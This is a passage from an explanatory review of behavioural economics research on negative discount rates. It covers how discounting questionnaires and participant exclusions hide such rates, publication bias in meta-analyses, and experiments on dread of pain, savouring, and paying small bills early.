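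### Questions that rule out a negative answer

Most evidence on discounting comes from choices between sums of money at different dates. Cohen and colleagues found 222 empirical papers in a 2014 search, and more than 60 percent used such choices. Many of these tests offer only pairs in which the later sum is larger.

A widely used example is a questionnaire of 27 choices by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues. Göllner, Ballhausen and colleagues (2018), in *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age*, gave a version in Swiss francs to people aged 9 to 101. Its first item is a choice between 68 francs today and 69 francs in 92 days. Researchers score the answers with a formula called a hyperbola:

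V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what the delayed sum is worth today, A is the delayed sum, D is the delay in days, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. To find the k at which the two options in the first item are equally good, set V to 68:

68 = 69 / (1 + 92k), so k = (69/68 − 1) / 92 ≈ 0.00016

The formula for r from the opening section turns this into a yearly rate of (69/68)^(365/92) − 1, or about 6 percent. The table shows the same calculation for three other items. Two of them come from *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* (Muda, Sawicki and Ginszt, 2021), which used the questionnaire to test whether a meal makes people more patient.

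| Item | k at which the options are equal | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 68 today or 69 in 92 days | 0.00016 | 6% |
| 69 today or 85 in 91 days | 0.0025 | 131% |
| 19 today or 25 in 53 days | 0.0060 | 562% |
| 14 today or 38 in 7 days | 0.245 | a number with 25 digits |

Someone who takes the 68 francs has a discount rate of at least 6 percent, while someone who waits for the 69 could have any rate up to 6 percent, including 4 percent, zero or −30 percent. Because the later sum is larger in all 27 items, a person with a negative rate waits every time. The usual scoring then gives them the lowest k on the list, about 0.00016, so they appear slightly impatient in the data.

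The questionnaire also has a consistency check, but it does not detect negative rates. The 27 items form nine groups of three, with the same k within each group. Muda and colleagues explain that researchers cannot estimate a person's k if fewer than 80 percent of the answers are consistent, and they excluded seven people for this reason. A person with a negative rate passes the check because they make the same choice on every item, which counts as perfectly consistent.

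One more item, a choice between 69 francs today and 68 francs in 92 days, would be enough to detect such people. Someone with a discount rate of −5.6 percent a year would be indifferent between the two, so anyone who waits for the 68 francs has a rate at least that low.

The scoring would also have to change. Many researchers, including Muda and colleagues, analyse the logarithm of k, which is undefined when k is zero or negative. A negative k also makes the hyperbola give implausible values. With a k of −0.001, a delayed sum would be worth twice its amount at a delay of 500 days and an infinite amount at 1,000 days.

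This makes little difference for most researchers' purposes. If a tenth of participants have a rate of −10 percent but are scored as 6 percent, the group's average rises by only 1.6 percentage points, which hardly matters when comparing groups whose rates reach hundreds of percent. But researchers cannot use the results to show that nobody has a negative rate.

Price lists can have the same limit. Göllner and colleagues also asked people to imagine that a friend who had won some money in a lottery offered them either 10 francs in a month or a smaller sum now, from 6 to 9.50 francs in steps of 0.50. The last three rows of the next table are additions that would allow people to express zero and negative rates.

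| Sum today, against 10 francs in a month | Yearly rate at which they are equal |
|---|---|
| 6.00 | about 45,800% |
| 8.00 | 1,355% |
| 9.50 | 85% |
| 10.00 (added) | 0% |
| 10.50 (added) | −44% |
| 11.00 (added) | −68% |

Everyone with a discount rate below 85 percent waits in all eight of the original rows and gets the same top score for patience. This group includes both people who want only the market interest rate and people with negative rates.

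The added rows are also too widely spaced to detect mildly negative rates over a month. Giving up 10.50 francs today for 10 francs in a month corresponds to a rate of −44 percent a year, so the list would miss someone with a rate of −5 percent. If the 10 francs come in a year instead, the rate is −4.8 percent. A fair test for mildly negative rates therefore needs either long delays or very small steps. Dean and Sautmann's list in Mali, which offered up to 400 francs today against 300 in a week, could detect only extreme cases.

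In a common staircase procedure, the computer adjusts the immediate sum until the person values it as much as 100 dollars later. *Parents, but not their children, demonstrate greater delay discounting with resource scarcity* (2023) describes combining the answers at five delays, from a day to a year, into a score between 0, for the most discounting possible, and 1, for none. Someone who would want 105 dollars now to give up 100 in a year ought to score above 1. But the computer never offers 105 because the immediate sum is always under 100, so the person scores about 1, like someone who is indifferent to the delay.

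### Excluding people who do not discount

Researchers who use these adjusting tasks often remove some participants before analysis. Many follow two rules for identifying disorderly data that psychologists Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel published in 2008. A participant's answers are suspect under the first rule if the value of the delayed reward does not fall in an orderly way as the delay grows, and under the second if the participant does not discount delayed rewards at all.

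In *Impulsivity and pain attentional bias in veterans receiving care* (2026), for example, researchers asked about a hypothetical 100 dollars at delays of up to five years, then excluded 24 patients with chronic pain and 6 people from the comparison group under the two rules. They explain that such participants may have answered at random or followed a rule of thumb instead of thinking about each choice.

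A person with a negative rate would be among those excluded. They would wait for the 100 dollars in every choice, so their answers would form a flat line at the top of the scale, as if they did not discount at all. Kirby's questionnaire assigns a low but positive rate to the same behaviour, so negative rates don't appear in either set of results.

This rule can also affect a comparison between groups. The veterans with chronic pain discounted more steeply than the comparison group, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.037). People who do not discount are the most patient participants, so if many of the 24 excluded patients did not discount, the remaining patients would look more impatient than the whole patient group. The size of this effect is unclear because the 24 also include people with disorderly answers.

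Other researchers have checked whether exclusion changes their results. In *Delay and Probability Discounting of Sexual and Monetary Outcomes* (2015), 87 percent of the money answers from people with cocaine use disorders were orderly, as were 88 percent of those from the comparison group. Leaving out the rest did not change which differences between the groups were significant. In the drug trial *No Evidence of Moderated Impulsivity Following Administration of the IMPase Inhibitor Ebselen* (2026), the rules flagged eight people, but the researchers kept them because the results were much the same without them. These checks are reassuring about comparisons between groups, but they do not show what the excluded people wanted.

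Describing unusual answers would be more informative than classing everyone as systematic or unsystematic. *Beyond Systematic and Unsystematic Responding* (2022) proposes latent class models, statistical models that divide participants into several groups according to their patterns of answers. People who always wait could then form their own group.

Some exclusions directly remove evidence of negative discount rates. In *Discounting and Impatience*, Greco and Rago (2023) asked 121 students at the University of Catania to make 43 choices between hypothetical sums of 80 to 300 euros. They dropped four students as inconsistent for preferring the later of two equal rewards, as someone with a negative discount rate would.

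Greco and Rago had a reason to exclude people who preferred the later of two equal rewards. They wanted to compare several discount functions, all of which assume that a reward's weight lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the wait for it grows. No choice of parameters could make these functions fit such people. Excluding them is defensible when the aim is to find the best formula for those who discount positively, but the results then describe only that group and are not evidence that everyone discounts positively.

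Four in 121 is 3.3 percent, but with a sample of this size the true share could be from about 1 to 8 percent. All four could also reflect careless answers.

### Telling a careless answer from a preference

Exclusion is easiest to justify when the reason doesn't depend on whether the answer implies a positive or negative discount rate. For example, a participant may fail a question that checks whether they read the instructions, or choose 100 euros today over 120 in a week and then 120 in a week over 110 today. Those two choices contradict each other for anyone who prefers more money to less, however patient they are. Researchers should also choose the rule before they see the data and report the results with and without the excluded people. If they treat someone as careless only because that person preferred to wait for an equal sum, they assume that nobody ever wants to wait, which is the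 point in question.

Such a rule is also poor at catching carelessness, because someone who answers at random picks the later of two equal rewards only half of the time. If all four students in Catania answered at random, about four others probably did too but happened to pick the sooner reward, and their data were kept.

Repeating the question would help distinguish a steady preference from random answers. A person who answers five such questions at random has a 1 in 32 chance of picking the later reward every time. About 128 people, more than the whole class, would have to answer at random for four of them to be expected to do so. The experimenter also has to swap the sides of the two options, since someone who always clicks on the right would otherwise seem to have a steady preference.

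Raising the sum offered today gives a stronger test of whether students prefer to wait or are clicking at random. A student who really wants the money later might choose 100 euros later over 100 or 105 today, but not over 120, whereas random clicking does not depend on the sums. The sum at which a student stops waiting also shows roughly how negative their discount rate is, which a choice between equal sums cannot show.

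Response times may also help distinguish real negative discount rates from careless answers. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, describe work by Chabris and colleagues, who assumed that people decide most slowly when two options are almost equally good. They estimated discount rates from response times and got nearly the same results as from the choices themselves. A student who is torn between 105 euros today and 100 later should hesitate over that choice and answer quickly when the gap between the amounts is large, while a careless student would probably answer equally quickly throughout.

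These tests can show that a preference is stable, but not that it is wise or that it comes from pure time preference. A student may misread the question the same way every time, or believe that the later payment includes interest. Asking people why they chose to wait can help identify these cases.

### Estimates that researchers leave out

Even when a test allows negative rates and nobody is excluded, the result may go unpublished. Matousek and colleagues looked for signs of this by combining 927 estimates of the discount rate from 56 published studies. The studies span four decades and include Loewenstein's experiment with the kiss and the shock, as well as work by Thaler and by Ben-Zion and colleagues.

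The estimated discount rates averaged 80 percent a year, with a median of 37 percent. Before Matousek and colleagues limited the influence of extreme values, the estimates ran from −40 to 1,370 percent. Negative estimates were rare and often came from questions about losses, such as whether to pay a fine or be ill now rather than later. Only 8.6 percent of the estimates came from questions framed as losses, compared with 89.1 percent for gains. Loss questions also generally gave lower rates, as the sign effect predicts. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference to the estimates.

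These figures describe estimates for groups, usually averages. A study can report a rate of 20 percent even if a tenth of its participants have negative rates, so the rarity of negative estimates is not evidence that negative rates are rare among individuals.

Matousek and colleagues looked for missing results with a funnel plot, a graph of each estimate's size against its precision. Precise estimates should cluster near the true average, while less precise ones should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of it, forming a funnel. If researchers tend to leave out low estimates, the funnel has fewer points on its low side.

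Suppose the true average rate is 33 percent. A precise study with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 5 percentage points will almost always give a rate between 23 and 43 percent. An imprecise study with a standard error of 50 points could easily give −20 or 90 percent. About a quarter of the imprecise studies would produce a negative rate by chance. If researchers discard the negative estimates, the average of the remaining imprecise studies is about 55 percent. If they also discard every estimate that is not significantly above zero, the average is about 120 percent.

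Less precise estimates should therefore be higher when selective reporting is at work. The funnel test checks this with a regression:

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error + chance variation

A positive b₁ suggests selective reporting, and b₀ is a rough estimate of the average rate that a perfectly precise study would find. Matousek and colleagues obtained a b₁ of 0.54, or 1.03 when they gave more weight to precise estimates. Because a straight line estimates the corrected average poorly, they also tried more elaborate methods.

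| Method | How it corrects the average | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately powered estimates | Averages only estimates precise enough to be reliable | 33% |
| Stem | Uses the most precise estimates, with a cut-off that balances bias against noise | 28% |
| Selection model | Gives more weight to kinds of results that seem to be missing | 25% |
| Endogenous kink | Assumes no bias among the most precise estimates and growing bias among the rest | 15% |
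| Fixed effects | Compares estimates only within the same study | 34% |
| Instrument | Uses the number of observations in place of the reported precision | 63% |
| p-uniform* | Finds the rate at which the studies' p-values would be evenly spread | 18%, not significantly different from zero |

Matousek and colleagues prefer 33 percent, the most cautious of the first four corrections. If that figure is right, selective reporting more than doubles the average published rate. The corrected averages range from 15 to 63 percent depending on the method, but all are positive. The missing estimates are therefore not evidence that the typical person has a negative rate, and many of them may be negative only by chance.

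Matousek and colleagues write that a zero or negative rate "makes little sense in most contexts", and they think a researcher who finds one is probably right not to build a paper around it. But when many researchers do the same, published rates are biased upward, because a rate that is too high by chance looks less suspicious. Researchers leave out a rate of −20 percent but keep one of 150 percent, because nobody can easily say whether 150 percent is absurd.

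Their view of negative rates is reasonable for sums of money that people can keep. It is less convincing for fines and illness, where their data contain negative estimates that dread could explain. A researcher who discards such an estimate may be discarding a finding instead of noise. In one of their checks, negative estimates that were not statistically different from zero seemed easier to publish than clearly negative ones, the reverse of the pattern for positive estimates. If so, the best evidence for negative rates is the hardest to publish, but there are too few negative estimates to be confident of this.

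Matousek and colleagues credit the journal's referees with pointing out two weaknesses in the case for selective reporting. One is that experiments may measure low rates more precisely than high ones. Consider a price list that offers 100 dollars today against 102, 105, 110, 150 or 200 in a year. If someone switches between 102 and 105, their rate is between 2 and 5 percent, a range of 3 percentage points. If they switch between 150 and 200, it is between 50 and 100 percent, a range of 50 points. High estimates would then have larger standard errors even if researchers published every result.

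The other weakness is that many designs rule out negative values. If every later sum is larger, as in Kirby's questionnaire, nobody can give a negative answer. The low side of the funnel is then thin because there were never any negative estimates to leave out. Kirby's studies are among the 56.

Matousek and colleagues repeated the test on subsets of the data to see how much these problems matter. Less precise estimates were still higher among the 313 estimates between 25 and 75 percent, where the lack of negative answers should matter little. For this group, b₁ was 0.08, or 0.54 with more weight on precise estimates. Among the 538 estimates between −50 and 50 percent, which leave out the very high rates, b₁ was 0.09, or 0.47 with more weight on precise estimates. They conclude that neither problem is likely to explain the whole pattern.

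But they concede that the slices are inconclusive if higher rates come with larger errors within each slice, and a price list whose steps keep widening would have this effect. One side of the funnel looks thin whether researchers withheld negative estimates or asked questions that could not produce them. To find out how common negative rates are, experimenters have to ask questions that allow negative answers and report the answers they get.

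## Tests of dread and savouring since 2006

Since 2006, several laboratories have let people choose between a stronger pain now and a weaker one later, and many people have chosen the stronger pain to get it over with. Researchers usually attribute this to dread. But dread can't explain the choice if the choice is the only evidence of dread, so researchers need separate evidence that people dread the pain.

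### Brain activity before a shock

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, looked for this evidence by scanning people's brains while they waited for an electric shock. Some participants chose a higher voltage rather than wait. Even when there was nothing to decide, these extreme dreaders differed from milder ones in how fast activity increased in the rear part of the cortical pain matrix, a set of brain areas that respond to pain.

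These brain responses are the closest thing to an independent measure of dread in people who also chose when to have real pain. If the extreme dreaders had only wanted to finish the experiment sooner, there would be no reason for their brains to respond differently when they had no choice to make. But a scanner does not measure displeasure, and more activity in these areas could mean that a person is already suffering or is paying close attention to the place where the shock will come.

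People's reports suggest that the wait is unpleasant. In *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala* (2025), participants in a scanner watched a countdown of about 19 seconds that ended in a painful shock, an unpleasant photograph and a sound such as a scream. They felt more fear and anxiety than during a countdown to something harmless, especially when they could not tell how long the wait would be. Participants did not choose the timing, so their ratings were not attempts to justify a decision. But this also means the ratings cannot show whether the most frightened people would have given something up to shorten the wait.

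### Real shocks and imagined dental pain

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues gave 35 people in London a long series of trials, each with five seconds of shocks to the back of the hand. A normal trial had about two shocks. In each of two sessions, participants made 95 choices between later bouts that were worse than normal, such as more shocks soon or fewer shocks after a longer wait. The delays ran up to about 15 minutes, and people always received what they chose. Their choices could not shorten the session or reduce the number of bouts, so nobody could leave early by taking the pain early.

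The sooner bout had more shocks in half of the choices and fewer in the other half, so someone who cared only about the number of shocks would choose the later bout half of the time. Story and colleagues excluded two people who did not find the shocks unpleasant. The other 33 chose the later bout only 29 percent of the time and took the larger number of shocks in about a third of all choices.

In a second experiment, 30 people imagined a painful 15-minute dental appointment, either that day or 1 to 237 days later. The instructions said that the timing would not affect their teeth and that they would be free on any date. The pain ranged from 16 to 60 percent of the worst imaginable dental pain.

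| Pattern of choices | Real shocks | Imagined dental pain |
|---|---|---|
| Hastened pain | 20 of 33 | 15 of 30 |
| Hastened it at short delays, but less at long ones | 2 of 33 | 0 of 30 |
| No clear preference about timing | 7 of 33 | 12 of 30 |
| Put pain off | 4 of 33 | 3 of 30 |

Of the 20 people who hastened real shocks, eight always chose the sooner bout, however many shocks it had. Story and colleagues count 26 of the 33 as showing some dread, but the table includes only patterns that were statistically clear. By either count, most people would accept more pain to have it sooner, and a few behaved as positive discounting predicts.

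### How dread builds up

If every minute of waiting is equally unpleasant, total dread grows in proportion to the delay, and even a pinprick would become unbearable if it were far enough away. Berns and colleagues had used a model of this kind, and it matched both choices and brain activity better than a model with positive discounting and no dread. Story and colleagues also considered that dread might be faint at first and grow as the pain approaches. In that case, a longer wait adds only more of the faint, early dread, so the total levels off.

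In their best-fitting model, dread at each moment is proportional to the discounted value of the coming pain. Suppose that each unit of delay multiplies the weight of a pain by g, which is less than 1, and that a is the strength of dread. A pain of size x after T units is then as bad as an immediate pain of size

x · [g^T + a · (g + g² + … + g^T)]

The first term is the pain itself, which counts for less the later it comes. The sum in brackets adds up the dread, from g^T at the start of the wait to g just before the pain. As T grows, the total approaches x · a · g / (1 − g). The person always prefers the earlier of two equal pains if a · g / (1 − g) is more than 1, and always prefers the later one if it is less than 1.

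The 1987 model of anticipation is similar but discounts the dread as well, so a pain can be worst at an intermediate delay. Only two people fitted this pattern, and they hastened shocks mainly at short delays.

The next table shows how bad a pain seems at different delays, compared with the same pain now. The rising dread column uses g = 0.9 and a = 0.2. The other two columns have the same value at a delay of 5 units, and neither discounts the pain itself at a positive rate.

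| Delay | Rising dread | Constant dread | Constant negative discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 3.11 |
| 40 | 1.79 | 3.62 | 9.65 |

With rising dread, the measured discount rate is about −5.5 percent per unit of time over a delay of 5 units, but only −1.4 percent over a delay of 40. Experiments with different delays could therefore find very different negative rates in the same person.

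Story and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. The table gives each model's score relative to a model in which only the amount of pain matters.

| Model | Real shocks (25 people) | Imagined dental pain (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of pain matters | 0 | 0 |
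| Positive discounting, no dread | +124 | −7 |
| Fixed cost for any delay | −368 | −373 |
| Constant dread | −689 | −676 |
| Rising dread | −988 | −755 |
| Rising dread, itself discounted | −895 | −629 |

The scores for real shocks exclude the eight people who always chose the sooner bout. No choice in the experiment had a big enough difference in shocks to make them wait, so a model could not estimate how strong their dread was. The comparison therefore covers only people with moderate dread or none, not the most extreme negative discounters.

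Story and colleagues did not score a constant negative discount rate because they had rejected it in advance. They thought it implausible that a tiny pain could become as bad as a severe one just because it was far away. If the weight of a pain rose by 2 percent a day, a pain 237 days away would count about 109 times as much as the same pain today. The choices also fit such a rate poorly. With real shocks, the preference for the sooner bout grew with the delay at first, but not clearly beyond about 20 trials. With dental pain, it kept growing up to the longest delays, but more and more slowly.

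Story and colleagues did not measure how participants felt while they waited, but inferred dread entirely from their choices. They cite earlier experiments in which people's heart rate and sweating rose roughly exponentially just before an expected shock. Those results support the idea that fear grows as pain approaches, but the experiments involved different people, who were not choosing between dates.

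### Pain described as relief

Story and colleagues also tested whether they could weaken the preference for early pain by describing the same shocks differently. In one session they described each bout by how many shocks it had above the usual two, and in the other by how many it had below an expected maximum. If the maximum is 14, for example, a bout of nine shocks is either seven extra shocks or a relief from five.

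People chose the sooner bout 73.7 percent of the time when the experimenters described extra shocks and 67.3 percent of the time when they described relief. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), and most people still hastened the pain. Nine people showed a clear effect in this direction, and all of them had hastened pain at some delay. The wording made no clear difference to those who did not care about timing.

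The best explanation within the model is that dread accumulates more slowly when people think of relief. Story and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion depends on their model. The wording may instead have changed how bad the shocks themselves seemed, they note, in which case the effect is not direct evidence about waiting.

### Imagined pain up to eight years away

In *Social discounting of pain* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020), 67 people imagined a treatment that would prevent dementia but required a bone marrow injection, causing half an hour of pain. They could have it this week or 4 weeks to 8 years later, and the strength of the pain depended on the date. Only three people generally preferred to put it off. The average score was 0.42, on a scale from −1 (always choosing the later date) to 1 (always choosing the sooner one).

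The average was also 0.42 when participants chose for the 50th closest person to them. They may have expected this person to dread the injection too, or they may have followed a general rule that it is best to get unpleasant things over with.

The model matched the choices much better when the unpleasantness of waiting did not depend on how strong the pain would be. This also fits poorly with ordinary dread. In Loewenstein's model, a pain that is twice as bad causes twice as much dread. Unpleasantness that stays the same however bad the pain looks more like the nuisance of having an appointment to keep.

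Story and colleagues say that they use "dread" as a label for choosing to have pain sooner, and that their formula could describe any disadvantage of waiting. Because the word is only a label for the choices, it cannot explain them. The experiment is good evidence that people choose to have imagined pain sooner, even when the delays last years, but it provides only weak evidence about their reasons.

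### Embarrassment, exams and rumination

Harris (2012), in *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, asked about a wider range of bad events. Many people preferred to have social rejection, embarrassment and pain sooner, but not losses of money or property. People may dread such losses less, or the effects of a loss may last so long that discounting outweighs the dread. Harris thought the results supported dread as the explanation, but Sun and colleagues object in *Pain Now or Later* that this conclusion rests on the choices alone, without direct evidence of dread.

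Sun and colleagues propose a broader account. They think people expect a delayed bad event to bring an extra harm that the experimenter never mentioned, which the researchers call the "outgrowth". It includes unpleasant emotions such as dread, but also rumination, meaning that people expect to be unable to stop thinking about the event. Someone might want to take an exam early because they could not concentrate on anything else, even if they were not very afraid of it. This account extends the dread explanation more than it replaces it, since in both, people hasten pain because they expect waiting to be worse.

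To test it, they asked 77 students when they would have a painful operation if the date made no difference to its success and the disease would not get worse. Of these, 74 percent chose a time within the next day. Another 75 students imagined that an exam planned for tomorrow could be postponed by three days, and two thirds did not want the delay.

The students then gave their reasons. The table shows the average share of each reason among those who wanted the event soon.

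| Reason | Operation | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting would make me anxious and stressed | 40% | 21% |
| It would distract me from other things | 9% | 26% |
| I want to be rid of the disease | 32% | not applicable |
| Something might change, such as forgetting what I revised | not applicable | 29% |
| I am already well prepared | not applicable | 14% |

About half of the reasons people gave concerned the wait itself, as the account predicts. The other half show that people can also choose to have a bad event sooner for practical reasons. A student who worries about forgetting the material, for example, expects to do worse on a later exam, so choosing an earlier one does not imply a negative discount rate. People may also invent reasons after choosing.

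Sun and colleagues therefore checked whether the wait is unpleasant by asking 31 postgraduates to rate their feelings every day for two weeks before a presentation that counted for 80 percent of a course grade. Anxiety, worry, stress and fear all rose as the day approached, happiness fell, and anger stayed about the same. This fits the model's rising dread better than constant dread would. However, the students probably also had more work to do in the last few days, and nobody offered them an earlier date.

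A final experiment measured expected feelings and choices in the same people. Sun and colleagues asked 256 students to imagine a 40-volt shock. One group compared a shock now with one in a week, and the other compared a shock in one week with one in two. The students also marked the total mental and physical pain they expected from each option. On average, they expected more pain from the later shock (8.6 against 6.0 in the first group), and those who expected a larger difference preferred the sooner shock more strongly. The article also says that 82 percent of the first group expected the immediate shock to hurt more, but this contradicts its averages and seems to be a slip.

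This measure of dread is barely separate from the choice, because someone who has chosen the immediate shock has a reason to say that waiting would be worse. About half of the students rated their dread before choosing, which reduces this problem, but they could still have decided before giving their ratings.

Story and colleagues suggest other reasons why people might choose to have pain sooner. Preparing for pain may interfere with other activities, such as looking for rewards. Signs of a coming pain may trigger some of the same reactions as the pain itself, as an inherited reflex that no longer serves a purpose. Or people may be less sure of coping with a pain that is further away. This last explanation does not require the wait to be unpleasant, since a person could feel calm and still choose to have the pain today, while they know they can handle it.

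### Why dread outweighs savouring

In *Kisses vs. Shocks*, Hardisty and Weber found that thinking about a future bad event affects people more than thinking about a future good one, even after allowing for the fact that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains. This difference would lead people to hasten pains more often than they put off pleasures. They attribute it to thoughts of a bad event being only unpleasant, whereas thoughts of a good one are both pleasant and frustrating, because people also want it now.

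They also found that the more people enjoy thinking about an event, the more they prefer to delay it. Enjoyment may lead people to delay, but people who have decided to wait may also talk themselves into enjoying the wait. In *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (2020), Hardisty and Weber report three main studies and twelve supplementary ones on the same question. People generally wanted good things, such as a snack, immediately. They often wanted to delay bad things, such as a bill, but this preference was weaker. Anticipation worked against both preferences, but differently for good and bad events.

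Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, measured the asymmetry using a yearly British household survey, with 125,026 answers from 13,969 people, rather than choices between dates. Each year, people said whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and whether they were better or worse off than a year before. They also answered 12 questions about their mental well-being, which together give a score from 0 to 36.

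Dawson and Johnson compared each person's well-being in different years, allowing for changes in their circumstances. The table shows the average change in the score compared with years when people reported no financial change.

| | Better off | Worse off | Ratio of worse to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected over the next year | +0.09 | −0.58 | 6.2 |
| Experienced over the past year | +0.52 | −1.06 | 2.05 |

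Actual losses hurt about twice as much as actual gains pleased, but anticipating losses hurt about six times as much as anticipating gains pleased. If people dreaded losses more only because losses matter more to them, the two ratios should be about the same. Dawson and Johnson therefore conclude that dread is itself roughly three times as strong as savouring. Like Hardisty and Weber, they attribute this to savouring being mixed with impatience.

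The exact ratio is uncertain because the effect of savouring is so small. The 95 percent confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.03 to 0.16, which would put the ratio anywhere from about 4 to over 20 even if the estimate for dread were exact. The survey also did not record how much better or worse off people expected to be, and someone who is already depressed may expect bad news. But respondents were not explaining a choice about timing, so the measure avoids the circularity in most of the experiments. It does not, however, include any choice to hasten a pain, and dread of a poorer year may differ from dread of a shock.

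Dawson and Johnson's main argument is that people are both cautious and impatient because dread is stronger than savouring. Suppose that someone will win or lose 100 dollars on a coin toss in three months. They do not discount, and they mind losing 100 dollars as much as they enjoy winning it. Weighted by its probability, each outcome counts for 50 dollars. Each month of waiting, savouring adds 5 percent of that amount for the possible gain, and dread subtracts 10 percent for the possible loss. Over three months, savouring adds 7.50 dollars and dread subtracts 15, so the wait makes the toss worse by 7.50 dollars. To avoid the wait, the person would accept an immediate toss with a prize of only 85 dollars and the same possible loss.

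In the survey, people whose dread exceeded their savouring by more were slightly less patient. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap went with a score about 1 point lower on a 100-point scale of willingness to put off gratification. Part of this link reflects neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions, and the link shrank to 0.6 points after Dawson and Johnson allowed for personality. They note that these correlations do not prove that dread causes impatience.

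### Pains and gains compared

The asymmetry helps to explain why negative rates are common for pains and rare for gains. Suppose that in the 1987 model a person's ordinary rate is 10 percent a year, savouring has a strength of 0.03 and dread is six times as strong, at 0.18. At very short delays, the person's rate is then 7 percent for gains and −8 percent for pains. The rate for gains would turn negative only if savouring were more than three times as strong. The ratio of six comes from worries about money, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

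In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) propose that good news increases savouring if it comes as a surprise, which may make some pleasures worth waiting for. This could explain why pigeons in earlier experiments came to prefer a 50 percent chance of food to certain food when the delay before food was long enough. Pigeons that chose the uncertain option immediately got a signal showing whether food was coming. Some pecked eagerly while they waited after the good signal, but stayed fairly quiet while they waited for food that had been certain from the start. The pecking is a sign of excitement separate from the choice.

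Iigaya and colleagues also found that people want advance news about a reward more when they must wait longer for the reward. This fits savouring, since early good news leaves more time to enjoy the prospect, although people may also just dislike not knowing. Participants chose when to hear the news, not when to receive the reward, so their choices do not show a negative discount rate. But if surprise does increase savouring, experiments on discounting may have been poorly suited to detecting it, because they usually offer gains that are certain from the start.

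## Experiments since 2010 that allow answers in both directions

Most experiments on money could not detect negative discount rates because their questions ruled out negative answers. Since about 2010, a few groups of researchers have given people equal room to hasten or delay an outcome. They found that negative rates were common for small payments and extra work, and rarer for money gains. Dread can explain why many people hasten a painful shock, but there seems to be no similar reason to hurry a ten-dollar payment, since few people dread one and paying early costs a little interest.

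### Small bills and large ones

Mitchell and Wilson took a first step in 2010 with questions about losing 10 dollars that allowed slightly negative rates. Of 64 people, 17 gave answers that implied a negative rate. Most of the questions still suited people with positive rates, as Palenik points out in *Zjawisko ujemnej stopy dyskontowej w oparciu o behawioralną hipotezę cyklu życia Shefrina i Thalera* (2017), a Polish article on negative discount rates. Participants may have taken this as a hint about the proper answer.

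Hardisty, Appelt and Weber (2013), in *Good or Bad, We Want it Now*, allowed equally for positive and negative discount rates. They asked people whether they would rather pay a tax bill now or in a year. The sum due now was 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars, depending on the group. According to Palenik, 83 percent of the 10-dollar group had a discount rate of zero or below. The share was 64 percent for 100 dollars, 32 percent for 1,000 and 25 percent for 10,000.

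These shares include people who were indifferent about when they paid, so fewer people had strictly negative rates. But indifferent people cannot make an average negative, and the average rates for the two smaller bills were significantly below zero.

In three studies, Hardisty and colleagues also found that people discounted large gains less than small ones, which is the usual magnitude effect, but unexpectedly discounted large losses more than small ones. They explain both patterns by a wish to have an outcome settled now, whether it is good or bad. This wish does not grow with the sum, so it matters most when little money is at stake. It adds to the ordinary reasons for wanting gains early but works against the ordinary reasons for paying losses late.

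Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral effects in time preference for losses depend on direction of delay discounting*, write this as a formula for the value today of a loss x at delay t:

V = d(t) · x + b

Losses are negative numbers, and d(t) is an ordinary discount factor below 1. The constant b is also negative. It stands for the extra displeasure of having a loss still to come, so escaping it works like a fixed bonus for paying now. Dividing V by x gives the overall weight of the delayed loss:

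D(t) = d(t) + b/x

Suppose d is 0.95 for a delay of one year and b is −1 dollar. Losing 10 dollars in a year is as bad as losing 9.50 + 1 = 10.50 dollars today. The delay makes the loss weigh 5 percent more, so the discount rate is −5 percent. Losing 100 dollars in a year is as bad as losing 95 + 1 = 96 dollars today, so the rate is 4 percent. (The formula for r in the opening section gives −4.8 and 4.2 percent.) The table also includes gains, assuming that waiting for a gain also costs the person a fixed 1 dollar.

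| Sum in a year | Equally bad loss today | Rate for losses | Equally good gain today | Rate for gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.50 | −5% | 8.50 | 15% |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 18 | 10% |
| 100 | 96 | 4% | 94 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 4.9% | 949 | 5.1% |

The discount rate for losses changes sign at 20 dollars, where the 5 percent saved by paying late equals the bonus for paying now. The same person therefore pays bills under 20 dollars at once and puts off larger ones, without any change in how they feel about time.

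A fixed bonus explains choices about the largest bills less well. A person with a d of 0.95 would need a bonus of at least 500 dollars to have a rate of zero or below on a bill of 10,000 dollars, and few people would pay that much just to get a bill out of the way. The quarter of the group with such rates probably either did not care about the date or disliked being in debt more the larger the debt was.

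### People who differ in direction

Myerson, Baumann and Green (2017), in *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, looked at how each person's choices changed as the delay grew. Participants filled in two similar questionnaires, one about immediate and delayed gains and the other about immediate and delayed payments. Almost everyone became less willing to wait for a gain as the delay grew, and people differed only in how quickly this happened.

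When participants chose between paying at once and paying later, most became more likely to pay later as the delay grew, as positive discounting predicts, but some became more likely to pay at once. Myerson and colleagues call this second group debt averse.

The fixed bonus cannot produce this pattern. It is the same whether the later payment is due in a month or a year, while ordinary discounting makes the later payment more attractive the further off it is. Someone with a fixed bonus should therefore become less keen to pay at once as the delay grows. Debt-averse people behave as if every month of owing money were unpleasant, much like people who dread a shock more the longer they must wait for it.

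The debt-averse participants were also more likely than the others to wait for a larger gain, and they scored lower on a measure of impulsiveness, so poor self-control does not seem to explain why they pay early. However, how their choices changed with delay does not show how much extra they would pay to be rid of a debt.

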